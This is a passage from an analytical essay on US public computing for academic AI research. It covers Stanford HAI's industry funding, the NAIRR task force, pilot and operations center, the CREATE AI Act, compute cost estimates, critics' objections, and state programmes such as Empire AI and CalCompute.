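Universities are not fully independent of companies either. According to its annual report, Stanford HAI had an income of $36.2 million in its 2025 financial year, of which $30.3 million was "gifts and other income". The accounts don't separate companies from individual donors, but HAI also reported securing $22 million for research and collaborations through its industry programmes, and funding more than 50 new projects through its corporate affiliates programme. Its leaders presented this as a success, writing that HAI had shown it could "sustain industry trust".

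Some of HAI's ties to companies are uncomfortable. IBM, which ranked first in the transparency index, joined one of HAI's affiliate programmes in the same year. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic has hired, is also an affiliate. Li has founded her own AI company, World Labs. There is no sign that any of these ties has changed a result, and the index's criteria are public, but critics object to similar ties at METR.

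HAI's main stated safeguard is openness. Stanford's standard terms for affiliate programmes require research paid for with members' additional funding to be shared with all members and the general public. Members can ask for the money to support a particular area or professor, but the programme's director decides how to spend it. These rules make it hard for a company to suppress a result.

They do less to stop companies from influencing which questions researchers ask. The affiliate programme supported well-known academic work on simulating human behaviour with AI agents, but also work closer to commercial products, such as a paper on statistical arbitrage, a method of trading for profit. HAI also lists insurance and marketing among the areas its projects covered.

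Public money would give researchers more room to choose other subjects. Sponsored research, which normally includes government grants, brought HAI just under $1.4 million in the same year, about 4% of its income. Professors usually hold federal grants through their own departments, so public funding for AI research at Stanford is higher than this figure.

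## What public computing did Etchemendy call for, and what has been built?

Li and Etchemendy first asked for much more than computers. Their 2019 plan, published by Stanford HAI, called for $3 billion for education and $2 billion to help entrepreneurs, on top of the $7 billion a year for research. They labelled only the research figure as annual, but the others must be too, because the plan's total was $120 billion over ten years. The research money would go partly to national and regional hubs set up with leading universities. It was about seven times the nearly $1 billion that the federal government had committed to AI research and development for 2020. For comparison, the entire 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) was $8.75 billion.

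The National Research Cloud proposed in 2020 was narrower. It would provide affordable computing, government data in a secure online environment, and expert help with both. Etchemendy and Li did not estimate its cost. They asked the government to begin by forming a task force from universities, agencies and companies. The letter from 22 universities made the same request. Stanford HAI held the letter back, although CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute* describes it as submitted.

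Explaining who the cloud was for, Etchemendy told Axios that for someone at a college in a state like Kansas, "there's no way for you to ..." (*Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*). On this view, a public service should reach many institutions, including those with no notable AI researchers.

### The comparison with particle physics

Etchemendy's 2024 comparison with physics suggests a different kind of programme. The government built a few very large accelerators and let physicists compete for time on them, rather than buying a better one for every physics department. Congress approved Stanford's accelerator in 1961, at a cost of $114 million. By the end of that decade, experiments there had found evidence that protons contain smaller particles, now known as quarks. A physicist from a small college could take part, but usually by joining somebody else's team.

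Stanford's accelerator stayed useful for a long time because it had no commercial rival. A public AI cluster would age much faster, because companies would soon have bigger ones and its chips would be out of date within about five years. The government would have to keep buying new hardware.

Li gave a second example in the same Hoover Institution interview, gene sequencing, which is arguably better because the public effort had a commercial rival. In 1998 a company called Celera set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project could finish. The public project carried on and gave its data away, which kept the genome open to everyone. But it had far more money, about $2.7 billion against the roughly $300 million Celera expected to spend. In AI, the companies have far more money than the government is likely to provide.

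Both cases support Etchemendy's claim that government can rescue a science that has outgrown university budgets, but they give little reason to think a public programme could keep up with richer companies. It may not have to if the aim is to support work that companies neglect, but then the question is how much computing that work needs.

### From the task force to the pilot

Etchemendy and Li got their task force within a year. Congress authorised it on 1 January 2021 in the annual defence bill, after HAI had worked on the idea with the 22 universities and lawmakers from both parties, according to Stanford RegLab, a policy research group at Stanford. In January 2023 the task force published a six-year, $2.6 billion plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Most of the money would pay for computing and other resources, with new investment every two years.

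Congress did not fund the plan. President Biden instead ordered NSF to run a pilot, which began in January 2024 with computing, data and software that federal agencies and companies contributed. The companies included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

The pilot continued after the change of president. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described large-scale computing as "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics", which is almost exactly Etchemendy's diagnosis. The plan's remedy was more modest. Zhang (2025) reported in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* that it called for "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations" and partnerships with the private sector.

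The result was the NAIRR Operations Center, which NSF announced in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center on an award of $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, whereas the 2023 task force had estimated that the equivalent body would need $55 million to $65 million a year, excluding the cost of computers.

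The center will run a web portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) does not allow the center to use its funding to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, or to run competitions to choose them. NAIRR therefore still depends on what agencies and companies contribute.

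In its first 18 months, the pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states with AI resources. After two and a half years, Bruch put the number at about 900, in all 50 states, though users in every state are not necessarily at small colleges. NSF counts over 800 research projects. Its announcement does not give the number of applicants it turned away, which would be a better guide to how much computing researchers still lack.

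### The bill

The CREATE AI Act, which would end NAIRR's dependence on each administration's support, came close to passing in the last Congress. Axios (2024) reported that committees in both chambers had approved versions of it by September 2024. That November, 78 leaders from universities, industry and elsewhere signed an open letter asking Congress to pass it. Russell Wald, by then HAI's executive director, called the bill "low-hanging fruit" in Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024), but said it would have to be attached to another bill that Congress had to pass. That didn't happen, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

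Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, reintroduced the bill in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Like Etchemendy, Obernolte worried that advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The committee's version is weaker than that vote suggests. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would require NSF's director to establish NAIRR only if the director first judges the pilot a success. That condition may not matter much, since NSF has already praised the pilot's results. A bigger weakness is that the text specifies no funding for NAIRR, although the committee approved $20 million a year for a federal AI standards centre on the same day. NAIRR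 would offer some free access, but the amount would depend on what Congress provided each year, and NSF could charge for anything beyond it. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits could use the service, as could small businesses that have received federal funding.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version in April 2026, the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). It would require NSF to set up NAIRR within a year of the bill becoming law, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

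The full House had not voted on H.R. 2385 by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. The bill will lapse, as its predecessor did, if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Obernolte has also put NAIRR into a broader draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which could help NAIRR pass as part of a package. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, Roll Call reported, and including NAIRR in such a contentious bill could prevent it from passing.

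NSF's own budget is uncertain too. The White House requested $4 billion for the agency in 2027, less than half the 2026 level, while a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Congress resisted a similar cut for 2026, giving NSF more than twice what the president requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Still, the 2023 plan for NAIRR would take about 5% of NSF's 2026 budget, and that much would be hard to find in a smaller budget.

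### How far the money would go

| Spending | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Research in Li and Etchemendy's 2019 plan | 7 billion |
| NAIRR, as the task force planned it in 2023 | 430 million |
| NAIRR Operations Center, 2026 | 7 million |
| Capital spending planned by four companies for 2026 | 650 billion |

The four companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and their planned spending for one year is about 1,500 times the yearly cost of the 2023 plan. That ratio overstates the gap in research spending, because most of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers. But even if only 5% of it supported research, that would be about 75 times the plan's yearly cost.

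The plan could still have been useful. At the price Texas A&M is paying for its cluster, $430 million would buy about 7,300 chips of the H100's generation. Under the assumptions used earlier for the university clusters, those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 40 days. American academics could then have trained a model approaching GPT-4 if they had all agreed to use the machine for nothing else. They still could not have matched the frontier models of 2026.

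The pilot works on a much smaller scale. One of its larger donations came from Voltage Park, a cloud company that pledged a million H100-hours in 2024. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that comes to

10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations,

or about a seventh of the 10^25 run.

The donation would, however, be enough to train smaller models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The donation would cover 17 such training runs, enough for a serious experiment in which researchers change the training data and compare the resulting models.

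However, NSF has to share its resources among hundreds of projects. If it divided the million hours equally among 800 projects, each would get 1,250 hours, or about six and a half days on a machine with eight chips. A team could use that to adapt an open-weight model to medical images or study what happens inside one. It couldn't investigate problems that appear only in the largest models, and it would struggle to repeat a big experiment that had gone wrong. The pilot has other computers, so this isn't the real allowance, but it illustrates how sharing a large donation among many users limits what each can do.

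The main difficulty with Etchemendy's two arguments for public computing is that the Kansas remark supports giving a little to many institutions, while the physics comparison supports giving a lot to a few projects. A programme with enough money could do both, but the present one cannot, and it has mostly given small amounts to many institutions.

NSF has made at least one larger investment. It is putting $75 million into a project to build fully open AI models for science, more than twice the whole award for the Operations Center. Nvidia is contributing another $77 million. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind OLMo, leads the project.

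### Objections

In 2021, while the task force was at work, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of large technology companies, objected that the project could strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. They argued that the government would probably rent computing from the biggest cloud providers, which would gain public money and more users. Free-market critics thought the government should stay out and let the companies provide cloud credits to academics.

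Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan, who had worked on Stanford's blueprint for the cloud, answered both groups in The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, which Etchemendy did not co-write. They told the first group that power over AI research was already concentrated in companies, and that doing nothing would make this worse. They wanted the government to buy commercial credits while it built its own system, since many universities had found commercial services three to eight times as expensive as running their own.

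They answered free-market critics with the example of satellite images. The US Geological Survey used to charge about $600 per image. After it made them free in 2008, researchers used them to study global warming, poverty and urban sprawl. Ho and colleagues put the benefits at $3 billion to $4 billion a year. This is a good argument for opening government data but a weaker one for public computing, because two people can use the same image at the same time but not the same chip.

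The promise of a public system was the best part of their reply to AI Now and Data & Society, and the government has only partly kept it. NSF is paying for a large new public computing facility led from Austin, which it has described as a key element of a future NAIRR. But the pilot relies heavily on donated resources, and the House bill directs NSF to seek more. The critics expected public money to flow to the companies, but in the pilot the companies have instead given a lot away. The critics were still right to worry about dependence, because a donor can stop giving, and a researcher whose work embarrasses a donor may need that donor's computers the following year.

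Public funding carries political risks. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants that the Department of Government Efficiency had judged too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reported that some of them funded work on detecting deepfakes and other aspects of AI. A researcher who replaces company money with federal money is not necessarily freer to choose a subject. Etchemendy doesn't discuss these risks in his texts, perhaps because most of them date from before the cancellations.

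Etchemendy told Axios that the government should provide data "in a privacy protective way". Removing names from medical records is not enough, because a date of birth, sex and postcode together can identify most Americans. A secure environment helps by letting researchers analyse records without taking them away. But an AI model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, so a team that trained one on Medicare records might be unable to release its weights safely. This conflicts with the openness that Etchemendy and their co-authors asked for in 2025.

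Progress on data has been slow, partly for this reason. The pilot has funded trials of secure environments, and NSF has selected ten datasets for it. This falls far short of opening the health records that Etchemendy and Li had in mind. The House bill would allow federal agencies to contribute to NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate", but would not require them to share anything.

### Other public programmes

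New York State has moved faster than the federal government. In 2024 it launched Empire AI, a consortium that gives public and private universities in the state a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The consortium started with more than $400 million. The state contributed $275 million of that, about eight times the five-year award for the NAIRR Operations Center. Empire AI concentrates its money in one place, as the physics comparison would suggest, but it doesn't help colleges in other states.

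California has a plan but no comparable machine. A September 2025 state law provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, and to report to the legislature by the start of 2027. The consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature.

The largest federal effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy runs it and is linking the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories. The department has also announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. It would have as many chips as xAI's 2024 cluster, so the government can evidently obtain computing on this scale when it wants to. But the government sets the mission's priorities, which include energy and national security, while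 Etchemendy argued for computing for researchers who choose their own questions. The Operations Center's deputy director told Bruch that the center is supposed to help by giving the wider research community access to the necessary computing and data.

### Linked centres

None of these programmes fully deals with the shortage of engineers that Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning described in their 2025 essay. They proposed a network of university centres with professional engineers on staff, so that academics could work in larger teams and share what they built. This is closer to how physicists work. If researchers elsewhere could join the teams, it could also ease the conflict between reaching many institutions and doing large projects.

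Such a centre would cost much more than the present arrangements. If it employed 25 engineers and scientists at $250,000 each, including benefits, its staff alone would cost about $6 million a year, nearly as much as NSF is paying for the whole Operations Center. The $250,000 figure is probably low, because AI companies also want these people. NSF already funds 29 AI research institutes, but each gets about $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year, according to Zhang. The agency could afford a few proper centres by merging some of these institutes, but the universities that lost one would object.

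Someone would also have to decide where to put the centres. Stanford would be an obvious candidate, which would revive the charge of rent-seeking. NSF's new programme of state and regional AI hubs may be the closest step so far towards such centres. It is meant to bring universities, governments, companies and charities together to widen access to computing and train people to use it, but the programme is not meant to build large models.
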